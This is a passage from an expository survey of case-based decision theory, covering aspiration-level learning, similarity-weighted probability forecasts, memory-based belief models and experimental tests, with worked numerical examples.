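Real boredom is also less regular than in the model. Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2026), in *History-dependent Preferences*, review psychological findings that liking often rises with the first few exposures and falls later, as with a new song. A constant utility per use cannot produce this pattern, because each use either always adds to the score or always subtracts from it. The order of past choices also doesn't matter in the simple model, so a dish the consumer ate a year ago bores her as much as one she ate yesterday. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest letting the weight of past uses fade with time.

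### How the aspiration level can lead to the best act

When one act really is better and the person wants to find it, both locking in and endless switching are costly. The outcome depends on the aspiration level. Let A pay 1 and B pay 3, this time measured from a fixed zero, and let her keep the same aspiration level H throughout:

| H | A and B relative to H | Long-run share of B |
|---|---|---|
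| 0 | 1 and 3 | all or nothing, depending on the first choice |
| 2 | −1 and 1 | all, after at most one use of A |
| 3.1 | −2.1 and −0.1 | 95% |
| 4 | −3 and −1 | 75% |
| 13 | −12 and −10 | 55% |

An aspiration level H between the two payoffs works perfectly, and one slightly above the better payoff works almost as well. The decision maker would need to know the payoffs to set H at such a level from the start, but Gilboa and Schmeidler show in *Case-Based Optimization* that she can reach one by adjusting H as she goes along.

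They assume a finite number of acts. Each act pays a random utility, drawn independently every time from a distribution that never changes and has a finite mean and variance. The person chooses by the case-based sum, measuring all past results against her current aspiration level. She adjusts that level "realistically" by moving it part of the way towards the best average payoff of any act she has tried:

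H(t) = α H(t − 1) + (1 − α) X(t),

where X(t) is that best average and α is a number between 0 and 1.

Realism alone does not ensure that she tries both options. If H starts at 0 and she tries A first, H rises towards 1 but never exceeds it, so A always looks satisfactory and she never tries B. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore add ambition, which can take two forms.

The simpler form is a high starting level. Suppose H starts at 11, with α = 0.5, and she tries A first. The next day H is 6 and A scores −5, so she tries the untested B. The best average is now 3, so H falls to 4.5, then 3.75, then 3.375. On those days A's single result scores −3.5, −2.75 and −2.375, while B scores −1.5, −1.5 and −1.125, so she stays with B. When payoffs are random, she has to try every act often enough for its average to be close to its true mean before H falls. The first theorem is that, for any given payoff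 distributions and any probability below 1, a high enough starting level makes the share of choices going to the acts with the highest expected utility approach 1 with at least that probability. The level required depends on the distributions, which she does not know.

In the second theorem, this dependence disappears because on certain days she ignores the adjustment formula and sets her aspiration level H a fixed amount h above the best average. Suppose she has been stuck with A for ten days and then sets H to 1.5. A's score becomes 10 × (1 − 1.5) = −5, so she tries B. The next day H is 2.25, A scores −12.5 and B scores 0.75, so she stays with B. The theorem states that the share of the best acts approaches 1 with probability 1, whatever the distributions and the starting value of H.

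These ambitious days must never stop, but they must become so rare that their share of all days falls toward zero. If they stopped, a few unlucky results could make her abandon the best act for good. If their share stayed fixed, she could keep using worse acts a fixed share of the time. It is just as important that her aspiration level be realistic. If it starts very high and never comes down, she uses all acts about equally, as the last row of the table suggests. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that it is more important "not to lose hope than to have great expectations".

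### Is the adjustment rule made to fit?

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule looks tailored to give the right answer in one respect, since the person chooses acts by their sums but sets her aspirations by the best average. Gilboa and Schmeidler acknowledge that using only sums or only averages does not seem to guarantee the best choice in the long run. With averages alone, she may never return to an act that did badly in its first few trials. With sums, an act she neglects keeps a roughly constant score while the scores of disappointing acts she uses keep falling, so she eventually tries the neglected act again.

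They defend the combination with the example of someone who eats out every day. When a visitor asks her for the best restaurant in town, she names the one with the best average, but she may eat elsewhere tonight because she was there yesterday. The example makes it plausible that people use both kinds of score, but boredom with a restaurant is an odd reason to gather information about uncertain payoffs.

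Some details of the formula can change without affecting the results. The weights in the adjustment can vary, she can skip days, and the ambitious days can come at random or depend on past results. The second theorem holds as long as H moves towards the best average except on ambitious days, and the increases on those days never die out or grow too large. It doesn't require her to re-evaluate old results when H changes. The first theorem does, because otherwise early results judged against a very high H could count against the best act for ever.

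Other plausible rules for setting the aspiration level fail, however. Guerdjikova (2004), in *Case-Based Decision Theory and Financial Markets*, studies investors who set it at the best result so far, the worst, or a mixture of the two. If the best result gets enough weight, investors keep switching between portfolios. Otherwise they can settle on a poor portfolio.

The theorem also assumes that experience with one act does not affect how any other is evaluated. Gilboa and Schmeidler expected a similar result to hold when acts, such as prices, are similar to one another, but Guerdjikova found that it generally does not. Suppose an investor can put everything into one of two assets or split her money equally between them. She has tried each asset once, and both results were one point below her aspiration level. Let d be the distance between two portfolios, with d = 1 between the two assets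 and d = 0.5 between either asset and the equal split. If similarity is 1 − d², each asset scores −1 and the untried split scores −0.75 − 0.75 = −1.5, so she avoids the split because it resembles both assets that disappointed her. If similarity is (1 − d)², each asset still scores −1 but the split scores only −0.5, so she tries it.

The first similarity function is concave, meaning that similarity falls slowly at short distances and faster at long ones. Guerdjikova shows that with such functions the investor ends up with an undiversified portfolio even if a mixture is better. In *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*, she approximately restores the result by making similarity "sufficiently convex", so that it falls steeply at first, and by modifying the adjustment rule. Shepard's exponential curve is convex, which is the right shape, but whether people's similarity judgements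 are convex enough is an empirical question.

The theorem therefore shows that someone who chooses by past cases can learn to choose like an expected utility maximiser if the same problem recurs indefinitely. It does not show that people do this, or give an upper limit on how long the learning takes. Gilboa and Schmeidler say that not everyone is both realistic and ambitious.

The idea that disappointment makes people search has mixed support. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* cites a 2018 review of research on organisations in which little more than half the studies found that results below the aspiration level trigger search. In the paper's own experiments, researchers gave participants either a high or a moderate target and had them choose repeatedly between investment options with unknown payoffs. Participants with the high target explored less and recovered more slowly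 when the payoffs suddenly changed.

The study's explanation is that a high target makes the better option easier to recognise. Suppose one option pays between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other between 0 and 1, with all amounts in each range equally likely. With a target of 1, the better option succeeds half the time and the worse one never does. With a target of 0.75, the better option succeeds 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, so a few trials are more likely to mislead. With fixed aspiration levels, the case-based sum predicts the opposite effect on exploration. At an aspiration level of 0.75, the better option's average payoff is above the person's aspiration level, and she eventually stops trying the other option. At 1, its average payoff only equals her aspiration level, so runs of bad luck keep sending her back to the worse option, though more and more rarely. The experiments do not refute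 the case-based rule, because a target set by an experimenter may not be the participant's own aspiration level, but they suggest that raising people's goals is not a reliable way to make them explore.

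## From similar cases to beliefs

The case-based rule goes directly from remembered results to a choice. A person can also turn remembered cases into probabilities, which she can use to calculate expected utilities or pass on to somebody else. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, describe a physician who must tell a patient how likely each outcome of a treatment is. She knows how her earlier patients fared, but they differed from this one in age, heart condition and other respects. Very few of them, or none, may match this patient exactly, and counting them all equally would ignore differences that could matter.

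Billot and colleagues suggest counting every past patient, but giving similar ones more weight:

P(outcome) = total similarity of past cases with that outcome / total similarity of all past cases.

Say the physician has treated five patients:

| Past patient | Outcome | Similarity to the new patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | full recovery | 0.9 |
| 2 | partial recovery | 0.6 |
| 3 | full recovery | 0.5 |
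| 4 | no change | 0.3 |
| 5 | no change | 0.2 |

The similarities add up to 2.5, so the chance of a full recovery is (0.9 + 0.5)/2.5 = 56%, of a partial recovery 0.6/2.5 = 24%, and of no change 0.5/2.5 = 20%. The plain frequencies are 40%, 20% and 40%, which the formula would also give if all five patients were equally similar to the new one.

If similarity depends only on the distance between patients, the formula is a standard statistical tool, the Nadaraya–Watson kernel estimator. The kernel is the function that turns distance into weight, and its width determines how much distant cases count. For example, Shepard's exponential curve, e^(−d/b), can be applied to two past patients, one at a distance of 5 who recovered and one at a distance of 15 who did not. If the width b is 5, their weights are about 0.37 and 0.05, so the chance of recovery is 88%. If b is 50, the weights are about 0.90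 and 0.74, and the chance is 55%, close to the plain frequency of one in two. Billot and colleagues consider the choice of similarity function an empirical question.

The formula works badly with very few cases. If the only patient on record recovered, it gives every new patient a recovery probability of 1, however different they are from the first. Billot and colleagues intend it for records that are large, but not large enough to contain many exact matches for every new patient.

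### Pooling two sets of cases

Two axioms lead to the formula. Invariance means that the order of the cases makes no difference. Recent cases can still count for more, because the description of a case can include its date. Concatenation means that a forecast based on two pooled sets of cases lies between the forecasts based on each set.

Suppose patients 1 and 4 were the physician's own and a colleague treated the other three. Based on her own patients, the chance of full recovery is 75% (0.9/1.2), and based on her colleague's, it is 38% (0.5/1.3). The pooled forecast of 56% lies between these two. For each of the other two outcomes, the pooled chance also lies between the two separate forecasts.

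Billot and colleagues prove that if a person's forecasts satisfy both axioms, each forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts that the individual cases would lead to on their own, with a fixed positive weight for each case. The formula above follows if we also assume that an outcome that has never occurred gets a probability of zero, and that relabelling the outcomes only relabels the forecast.

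The proof is geometric. With three possible outcomes, every forecast is a point in a triangle. Suppose three past patients individually lead to forecasts A, B and C, which do not lie on one line, and let G be the forecast from all three together. The forecast from the first two must lie on the line between A and B. It must also lie on the line from C through G, because adding the third patient to the first two gives G. These lines meet at a single point, which must be the physician's forecast from the first two patients. Repeating the step fixes her forecast for every larger set. With only two outcomes, all forecasts lie on one line and the construction fails, so the theorem requires at least three.

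In the physician's problem, each patient who recovered fully, taken alone, leads to the same forecast of certain recovery. The original paper allowed for such ties but did not deal with them. Wang (2019) extends the theorem to cover them in a comment with the same main title, *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*.

Concatenation is closely related to the combination axiom for choices. In *Cognitive Foundations of Probability*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2002) apply that axiom to predictions: if one outcome is more likely than another given each of two memories, it must be more likely given both. They quote a theorem from a companion paper, published in 2003 as *Inductive Inference*. It shows that the combination axiom, together with the Archimedean axiom, the diversity axiom and a consistent ranking for every memory, implies that each case c gives each outcome x a degree of support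 v(x, c). The person considers x more likely than y if x has the larger total support.

This rule allows a case to support outcomes other than its own, so a partial recovery might partly support the prediction of a full one. Kernel density estimation, which statisticians use to estimate how common different values are, has the same form. To estimate the distribution of people's heights from a small sample, a statistician draws a small hump over each observed height and adds up the humps. Here v(x, c) is the value at x of the hump over observation c.

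The combination axiom restricts only the order of the outcomes, while concatenation restricts their probabilities. The diversity condition again requires varied cases, but *Second-order Inductive Inference* (2019) points out that past cases may be so alike that resampling them never changes the ranking.

The similarity-weighted average of past utilities violated the combination axiom when the parent compared two acts, because each act had its own total similarity in the denominator. The forecast formula avoids this problem because all outcomes share one denominator. But if the physician compares two treatments using a separate record for each, Simpson's paradox can occur again.

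### When the pooled cases show a pattern

Billot and colleagues concede that the concatenation axiom is implausible in two kinds of situation. One is when people learn from the cases themselves what makes cases similar. Suppose the parent wants to know whether tonight's sitter, a student with a car, will be on time. She has one record of her own and one from a friend:

| Record | Sitter | Car | Result |
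|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | student | no | late |
| Her own | agency | yes | on time |
| Her friend's | agency | no | late |

The parent cannot tell from her own record whether sitters are punctual because they have cars or because they come from the agency, so 50% is a sensible forecast. Her friend's record contains a single case, a late sitter, which on its own is no reason to raise the forecast. But the two records together contain two agency sitters, and only the one with a car was on time. They also contain two sitters without cars, and both were late, although one was a student and the other came from the agency. This suggests that punctuality depends on having a car rather than on coming from the agency, so the parent should raise her forecast above 50%. Learning about another late sitter has made her more confident that tonight's will be punctual. Three cases are weak evidence,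 but the evidence would be compelling if each row stood for twenty evenings. The formula cannot produce this conclusion because it takes the similarities as given.

The other situation combines learning from cases with deduction. Billot and colleagues mention someone who estimates how often a coin lands heads and then predicts several future tosses. Suppose one record has nine heads in ten tosses and another has one head in ten. If the person takes these frequencies as the chance of heads, the chance that the next two tosses differ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% under either record. The pooled record has ten heads in twenty tosses, which gives a chance of 50% instead of one between the two separate estimates, both 18%. The combination axiom also fails, because each record makes two matching tosses more likely than two different ones, while the pooled record makes them equally likely.

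Pooling can also reverse a choice between theories. If support is the logarithm of the probability that a theory gives to a case, the theory with the most total support is the one with the highest likelihood, and ranking theories this way satisfies the combination axiom. But many people also prefer simple theories. *Simplicity and likelihood* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2010) gives axioms for adding a fixed number to each theory's log-likelihood, which can represent the theory's complexity. A well-known special case, the Akaike criterion, subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood for each parameter that a theory fits to the data.

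If a coin lands heads 24 times in 40 tosses, the theory that it has a 60% chance of heads fits about 0.8 better than the theory that it is fair. That is less than the deduction of 1 for estimating the 60% from the data, so the fair-coin theory scores higher. Another 40 tosses with 24 heads give the same result. For all 80 tosses together, the advantage in fit is 1.6 and the deduction is still 1, so the biased-coin theory scores higher.

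### Which cases come to mind

The formula assumes that the physician can consult all her cases. But in recent economic models of memory, the present situation acts as a cue that brings similar experiences to mind, and these interfere with the recall of others. *Memory, Attention, and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2020) illustrates this with a thirsty traveller at an airport. His norm, the price and quality he regards as normal, is an average of his past experiences of buying water, weighted by their similarity to the cue.

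For instance, let the traveller have bought water eight times in town for €1 and twice at airports for €4. When he enters an airport, his airport purchases have a similarity of 1 to the situation and his town purchases have a similarity of 0.1. His norm for the price is then

(8 × 0.1 × €1 + 2 × 1 × €4)/(8 × 0.1 + 2 × 1) = €3.14,

compared with a plain average of €1.60. The town purchases have 29% of the total weight. If he had bought water at an airport only once, they would have 44%. This is interference: the town purchases are just as similar to the situation in both cases, but additional airport memories crowd them out.

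The price also acts as a cue. Once the traveller sees a price tag of €4, past purchases at €1 become even less similar to the current one. If this divides their similarity by five, the norm rises to €3.78 and the price hardly surprises him. A first-time traveller who has only bought water in town has a norm of €1, so the price surprises him by €3. In the model, people overreact to large surprises and largely ignore small ones. Suppose the water is worth €5 to both travellers, and the first-timer gives his surprise a weight of 1.5. The experienced traveller buys the water, but the first-timer values the purchase at 5 − 1 − 1.5 × 3 = −€0.50 and walks away, although he would have gained €1.

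Bordalo and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why people are more likely to buy a convertible if they test-drive it on a sunny day. The sunshine reminds them of earlier sunny drives and makes it harder to recall driving in the snow. The model implies a weaker effect where the weather varies less, and in the sales data they cite, buyers in Miami responded less to a sunny day than buyers in Chicago. But the norm is still a similarity-weighted average of every stored experience, whereas selective memory in the everyday sense leaves some experiences out.

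### Estimating a probability by trying to remember

Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *Memory and Probability*, take this step. When a person compares two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, she tries to recall examples of each. While she is thinking of H₁, the probability that experience e comes to mind is

r(e, H₁) = S(e, H₁) / Σ S(u, H₁),

where S(e, H₁) is the average similarity of e to the examples of H₁ and the sum runs over all experiences u in memory. She makes the same number of attempts for each hypothesis. Attempts that bring up something else count as failures, and her estimate for H₁ is its share of all successful attempts.

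Suppose she has seen ten words, of which four are animals and six are first names, and has to estimate the share of animals. The average similarity is 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. When she thinks of animals, the chance of recalling one is 4 × 0.5/(4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.1) = 0.77. When she thinks of the other words, the chance of recalling a name is 6 × 0.5/(6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.88. With many attempts, her estimate for animals approaches 0.77/(0.77 + 0.88) = 47%, although the true share is 40%.

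If the names are replaced with six unrelated words, such as "sled" and "pure", whose average similarity to each other is only 0.2, the chance of recalling one of them falls to 6 × 0.2/(6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.75, and her estimate for animals rises to 51%. The animals are the same, but the alternative is harder to recall because its words have so little in common.

Bordalo and colleagues tested this online with students at Bocconi University. Each student saw 40 words one at a time, without knowing what the questions would be. The students then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen word named an animal and listed the words they remembered.

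| Words shown | Alternatives to "animal" in the question | Students | Average estimate for animals | Animals among recalled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 animals, 32 names | anything else | 244 | 22.5% | 40% |
| 16 animals, 24 names | anything else | 244 | 41.0% | 54% |
| 16 animals, 24 unrelated words | anything else | 241 | 52.7% | 66% |
| 16 animals, 24 names | men's names, women's names | 234 | 38.9% | 50% |

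The third row shows the large effect. Replacing the names with unrelated words raised the average estimate by almost 12 percentage points, turning a minority of animals into a perceived majority. The model also predicts that people overestimate a category more when it is rarer, but the evidence is weak. The overestimate was 2.5 points when animals made up 20% of the words and 1 point when they made up 40%, a difference that was only marginally significant.

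Students who recalled relatively more animals also gave higher estimates, as the model predicts. But those who saw unrelated words may have paid less attention to them or stored them less well, so recall may not be the whole explanation. Comparing the second and fourth rows avoids this problem, because the words were the same and only the question differed. Listing the two groups of names separately in the question lowered the estimate for animals by only 2.1 points.

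### How recall departs from the case-based rule

Under the case-based rule, every stored case counts toward the score, and its weight does not depend on the other cases. In the recall model, the person uses only what comes to mind, so she may give different estimates at different times from the same memory. More attempts at recall reduce this randomness but do not remove the bias. Each hypothesis also has its own denominator, so interference does not cancel out when she compares hypotheses, and the wording of a question can change her answer.

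A second experiment by Bordalo and colleagues separates the recall model from similarity-weighted frequencies especially well. Participants saw 20 orange and 20 blue images, each either a word or a number, and then estimated the chance that an orange image was a word. There were eight versions, with 144 to 158 participants each. In two of them, 11 of the 20 orange images were words, so the correct answer was 55%. The blue images were all numbers in one of these two versions and all words in the other.

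The blue images are irrelevant, but if someone treats them as partly similar cases and gives each a weight of 0.3, the formula of Billot and colleagues gives an estimate of 11/26 = 42% when the blue images are numbers and 17/26 = 65% when they are words. With no weight on the blue images, the estimate is 55% either way. No similarity function that treats all blue images alike can make the estimate fall when blue words replace blue numbers.

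In the recall model, the estimated share of words among the orange images is lower when the blue images are words than when they are numbers. Suppose each difference, in colour or in type, multiplies similarity by 0.3. When all the blue images are words, they interfere with recalling orange words, and the chance of recalling one is 11/(11 + 9 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.3) = 0.56. Orange numbers are easier to recall, at 9/(9 + 11 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.09) = 0.64, because the blue words differ from them in both colour and type. The estimate for words is therefore 0.56/(0.56 + 0.64) = 47%. When the blue images are numbers, the same calculation gives 59%.

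Participants' estimates moved in this direction. They were too high when the blue images were numbers and too low when the blue images were words. Participants also correctly recalled fewer orange words when the blue images were words, although they listed more words as orange, probably because they were guessing. When 14 of the 20 orange images were words, participants did not overestimate their share even when all the blue images were numbers. In the model, this happens because interference from the other hypothesis pulls estimates towards 50%.

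In the earlier paper *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2020) proposed that a cue is less likely to retrieve something that also occurs often in other contexts. They tested this by showing people two groups of coloured images. When one group contained fewer images of a colour, people recalled that colour from the other group more often.

Despite these results, similarity-weighted frequencies remain as good a guide to what a physician should believe, because she can consult written records, which do not interfere with one another. But the results suggest that people who rely on memory will misjudge broad categories. *Memory and Probability* includes a model of unexpected expenses, such as a broken window or a toothache, which have little in common except the cost. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a large expense, split equally among very many causes, and that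 experiences with different causes are half as similar as experiences with the same cause. In this model, a person who thinks about unexpected expenses in general estimates the chance at about 9.5%. If she considers each cause separately, her estimates add up to 20%. She would therefore save slightly too little for unexpected expenses in general, but overpay for a set of insurance policies that each covered one cause.

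Conlon and Kwon apply a related model, in which people form beliefs from cues, to saving and risky investment. They use it to explain, among other things, why investors diversify too little. Guerdjikova traced this under-diversification to how investors score the cases they remember.

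## Experimental tests of the case-based rule

To predict a choice from the case-based rule, an experimenter has to know which past cases a person has in mind and how similar she finds them to the present problem. Most researchers control the cases by giving participants a ready-made set. Their methods for handling similarity vary more. Some assume a similarity function, others estimate one from data, and one group measures similarity without a formula.

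### Choosing an output level from four past markets

Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015), in *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making*, asked students at Texas A&M University to act as a monopolist selling in 30 unrelated markets. In each market, students chose to produce 50, 100, 150 or 200 units. They saw four past scenarios, one for each output level. Each scenario showed the resulting profit and five market conditions, such as wind, humidity and temperature. Some students also saw a report on the same five conditions in the current market.

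The conditions appeared only as squares, triangles and circles. Students read that a transmission error had replaced the real values, but that the same symbol always stood for the same value of a given condition. They could therefore tell only whether two values matched, and could not draw on memories from outside the laboratory, for example by reasoning that hot weather keeps shoppers at home. Grosskopf and colleagues therefore assumed that similarity is the number of matching conditions divided by five, which is Tversky's contrast model with no weight on distinctive features. They used profit as utility and set the aspiration level to zero.

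Their sample screen works out as follows:

| Scenario | Matching conditions | Profit | Similarity × profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 2,380 | 1,428 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 3,880 | 2,328 |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 5,580 | 1,116 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 4,240 | 848 |

Scenario 2 has the highest score, so the case-based choice is its output, 100. A student who ignores similarity and copies the most profitable scenario chooses 150, the output in scenario 3. The two rules' predictions differed in 23 of the 30 markets.

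Of the 133 students, 72 saw the report on the current market. The other 61 saw only the past scenarios, so they had nothing to compare them with. Within each group, some students learned their profit after every market (immediate feedback) and others only at the end (delayed feedback). For the 72 students with a current report, the table shows how many of them each rule predicted well:

| Feedback | Rule | Better than chance | More than half of choices | More than two thirds |
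|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed (33 students) | case-based | 97.0% | 39.4% | 18.2% |
| Delayed | highest profit | 60.6% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| Immediate (39 students) | case-based | 79.5% | 25.6% | 15.4% |
| Immediate | highest profit | 87.2% | 20.5% | 10.3% |

The case-based rule predicted choices clearly better than the highest-profit rule when feedback was delayed, and about as well when feedback was immediate. Grosskopf and colleagues suggest that immediate feedback leads people to respond to their recent profits, even though the markets are unrelated.

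The 97% is weaker evidence for the case-based rule than it seems, because some agreement with the rule occurs without any case-based reasoning. A high past profit makes an output level more attractive under either rule. Someone choosing at random would agree with the case-based rule in 7.5 markets on average. According to the individual results in the paper's appendix, 22 of the 31 students who had delayed feedback and no current report also agreed with it more often than that, although they could not have judged similarity.

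With delayed feedback, the choices of students who saw the current report matched the case-based rule in about 15 of 30 markets on average, compared with about 9 for students who did not see it. With immediate feedback, the averages were about 12 and 9. Information about similarity therefore moved choices in the predicted direction, but individual students differed widely. In the group with delayed feedback and a current report, two students followed the case-based rule in 27 markets, while another chose the option with the highest past profit in 29.

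The exact similarity formula matters little here, because a more general formula makes the same prediction in all but one market. But a student could also have copied the scenario with the most matches and used profit only to break ties. This simpler rule agrees with the case-based rule in 27 of the 30 markets, so the experiment cannot show that students weighed profit against similarity.

The result depends much more on using a sum and an aspiration level of zero. Each output level appears in only one scenario, so its similarity-weighted average profit is the profit in that scenario. An averaging version of the case-based rule is therefore the same as the highest-profit rule, so the better fit of the summing version under delayed feedback is evidence for adding over averaging. Raising the aspiration level also changes the prediction. With an aspiration level of 4,020, the average profit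 on the sample screen, scenario 2 scores 0.6 × (3,880 − 4,020) = −84 and scenario 3 scores 0.2 × (5,580 − 4,020) = 312, so the case-based choice becomes 150. When Grosskopf and colleagues repeated their analysis with this aspiration level, the rule no longer predicted more than two thirds of any participant's choices.

Each output level had only one scenario, so students also never had to add up several results of the same act. The experiment tests whether similarity affects choice, but it provides little evidence about how people combine a long record of results.

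### Repeated choice and cooperation

Repeated choice gives people a longer record to draw on. In *Experimental evidence on case-based decision theory*, Ossadnik, Wilmsmann and Niemann (2013) studied repeated choice under structural ignorance, where participants know neither the possible outcomes nor their probabilities. They compared the case-based rule with a model of reinforcement learning, in which people become more likely to choose options that have succeeded, and with three classical criteria for decisions without probabilities. Maximin picks the option with the best worst outcome, maximax picks the option with the highest possible outcome, and the pessimism-optimism criterion picks the option with the highest weighted average of its worst and best outcomes.

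Suppose option A has paid 1 and 10, and option B has paid 4 three times. On these payoffs, maximin chooses B and maximax chooses A. The pessimism-optimism criterion with equal weights also chooses A, by 5.5 to 4. The case-based sum with equal similarities and an aspiration level of zero chooses B, by 12 to 11. With an aspiration level of 3, it chooses A, by 5 to 3.

Ossadnik and colleagues found that the case-based rule explained choices significantly better than any of the alternatives. Its advantage over the three classical criteria is not very surprising, because they use only extreme outcomes and ignore how often each occurred. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because, when the same problem recurs, the case-based score is a running total of past results, and many reinforcement models use something similar.

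Radoc notes that the case-based participants in this experiment earned less than those who followed maximin, maximax or the pessimism-optimism criterion. A rule can therefore describe people's behaviour accurately even if following it earns them less than other rules would. Settling too early on an acceptable option would explain the lower earnings, though other explanations are possible.

In a game, the results in a player's memory also depend on what other people did. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 25 and mutual defection 10, while a lone defector gets 30 and the cooperator gets 5. With an aspiration level of 15, a player who cooperates and meets a cooperator adds 10 to cooperation's score, so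 she cooperates again. If she meets a defector on her first attempt, cooperation scores −10, and she switches to defection, which still scores 0.

Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, applied the theory to data from repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments by Camera and Casari. The theory fitted changes in the overall rate of cooperation better than the existing probit model, a standard statistical model of choices between two options. This suggests that remembered results can account for patterns of cooperation in a group. The fit is weaker evidence about how individuals choose, because different mixtures of individual rules can produce the same overall rate.

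### Apartment rents and sale prices

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't control which cases people have seen, but they can estimate a similarity function from the data. In *Rule-Based and Case-Based Reasoning in Housing Prices*, Gayer, Gilboa and Lieberman (2004) estimated one from the asking prices of 1,240 apartments for rent and 219 for sale in and around Tel Aviv. They assumed that an owner sets her price at the average of other asking prices, weighted by similarity. Similarity is 1/(1 + d), where d is a distance based on features such as the number of rooms, the floor and air conditioning. If one apartment at distance 1 is listed at 900 and another at distance 3 is listed at 600, their similarities are 0.5 and 0.25, and the predicted price is (0.5 × 900 + 0.25 × 600)/0.75 = 800.

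The alternative was a linear regression, which represents a general rule such as a fixed amount per room. Gayer and colleagues expected similarity to work better for rents and the regression to work better for sales. A tenant mostly needs to know what the apartment is worth to live in, while a buyer has to think about what others will pay when she resells. The researchers argued that a market can agree on a simple rule more easily than on a large collection of cases.

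Both models were fitted to three quarters of each data set and used to predict the remaining quarter. The similarity model's total squared error was 22% lower than the regression's for rents but 26% higher for sales.

Part of this difference comes from the number of apartments, since the similarity model needs enough comparable cases. Gayer and colleagues checked this by fitting both models to smaller samples of the rental data. With 930 apartments, the regression's squared error was 28% larger than the similarity model's, but with 165, about as many as in the sales sample, it was only 10% larger. Even at that size, the similarity model predicted rents better, so the kind of market may matter too. By their other measure, fit to the sample itself, the regression did better on the small rental sample too.

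The estimated similarity function for rents comes close to sorting apartments into categories. The number of rooms has such a large weight that two apartments that differ only by one room have a similarity of about 0.02, compared with 1 for identical apartments. Two apartments that differ only in air conditioning have a similarity of about 0.17. An owner using this formula would compare her apartment almost entirely with others that have the same number of rooms.

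A similarity-weighted average could predict rents well even if no owner reasoned from similar cases, because it can fit a curved relation between features and rent, which a linear regression cannot. The data also contain no choices between acts, so they are relevant to case-based forecasts but not to the case-based sum.

### Measuring similarity without a formula

Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017), in *Making case-based decision theory directly observable*, test the theory without assuming or estimating a similarity formula. Filko (2013) describes the method and the two experiments in detail in *Momentous Choices*. Students at Erasmus University in Rotterdam bet either on single-family houses in the Dutch province of South Holland or on apartments in North Brabant. The bet paid €3 plus €10 for each percentage point that prices of the chosen kind of property rose during the month. Before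 choosing, students saw how fast prices of other kinds of property had risen over the past three years.

One student learned that houses in North Holland had gained 15.9% a year. He bet on the Brabant apartment when houses in Limburg had supposedly gained 100%, and on the South Holland house when they had supposedly gained nothing. The experimenters varied the Limburg figure over nine choices and found that he was indifferent between the two bets at 19.8%, which was 13.8 points above the true figure of 6%.

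The experimenters also kept the Limburg figure at 6% and varied the North Holland figure. Suppose this student becomes indifferent when North Holland's growth falls by 6.9 points, to 9.0%. This fall and the 13.8-point rise in Limburg each offset the same initial preference for the South Holland house, so a point of growth in Limburg counts half as much (6.9/13.8) for the Brabant apartment as a point in North Holland counts for the South Holland house.

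The method needs no similarity formula. The experimenters also do not need to know the student's aspiration level or what else he knows about housing, because both are the same in the two comparisons and cancel out. The method assumes that utility rises linearly with the growth figures, and a separate check found no evidence against this.

Paying participants for their choices was difficult because they could not forget a case when asked to. Each student therefore received a sealed envelope containing one set of true growth figures, and knew that many of the figures in the experiment would be invented. The payment depended on the choice the student made when shown the figures in the envelope. Students did best to treat the figures in each question as the only true ones, because if that question was in the envelope, any conflicting figures elsewhere were false.

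In the first experiment, with 53 students, North Holland houses counted in favor of the South Holland house about as strongly as Utrecht apartments did for the Brabant apartment. Limburg houses had less influence, but overall they counted in favor of the Brabant apartment. Limburg borders North Brabant, so location seems to have mattered more than property type.

The weight of Limburg houses changed, however, when students also saw the figure for Utrecht apartments (p = 0.007). Filko's explanation is that Limburg looks like evidence about nearby Brabant when it is listed only with North Holland, but when the list also includes an apartment, students are more likely to notice that the Limburg property is a house. This change in weight is reasonable, but the case-based sum does not allow it because each case has a fixed weight.

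Bleichrodt and colleagues found that people violate the separability of cases, which both the original rule and its extension with act similarity require. Radoc describes the result as a violation of act separability, but the experiment tested the extension, in which every case can already count for or against both bets. Filko points out that people also violate the corresponding condition in expected utility theory, so the result does not favour that older theory.

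The second experiment, with 23 students, used apartments in Limburg and Gelderland instead of the ambiguous Limburg house and the Utrecht apartment. Students contradicted themselves in 7% of repeated choices, down from 23%, and all the predictions of the case-based rule held. This suggests that adding up cases may work when each case clearly favours one option. But 23 students are too few to rule out a moderate violation.

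### When people can work out the odds

Radoc, Sugden and Turocy tested whether people also reason from cases when they could calculate the probabilities. They showed 226 participants a blue and a yellow game board, each with 100 closed boxes. Either 10 or 30 boxes on a board contained £20, and the rest were empty. In one treatment, the number of winning boxes on one board was independent of the number on the other. In the second, both boards had the same winning boxes. In the third, one board had 30 winning boxes and the other had 10. Participants knew which arrangement applied.

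Each participant watched five boxes being opened on each board. She then received the right to open one random box on one of the boards and stated, for 35 prices between 20p and £20, whether she would sell that right. In the treatment with opposite boards, wins on the other board lower the expected value of a play on her own. Someone who has seen two wins on her own board and none on the other should expect £5.78 from a play, and someone who has seen the reverse should expect £2.23. A person who judges each board mainly by its own cases would give too little weight to the other board.

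The researchers separated this tendency from correct reasoning by comparing participants whose evidence was equally good. When the boards were identical, for example, two wins on a participant's own board and none on the other were worth as much as none on their own and two on the other. Case-based reasoners should still ask for more money in the first situation. The difference was not significant when the boards were identical (p = 0.33) or opposite (p = 0.41).

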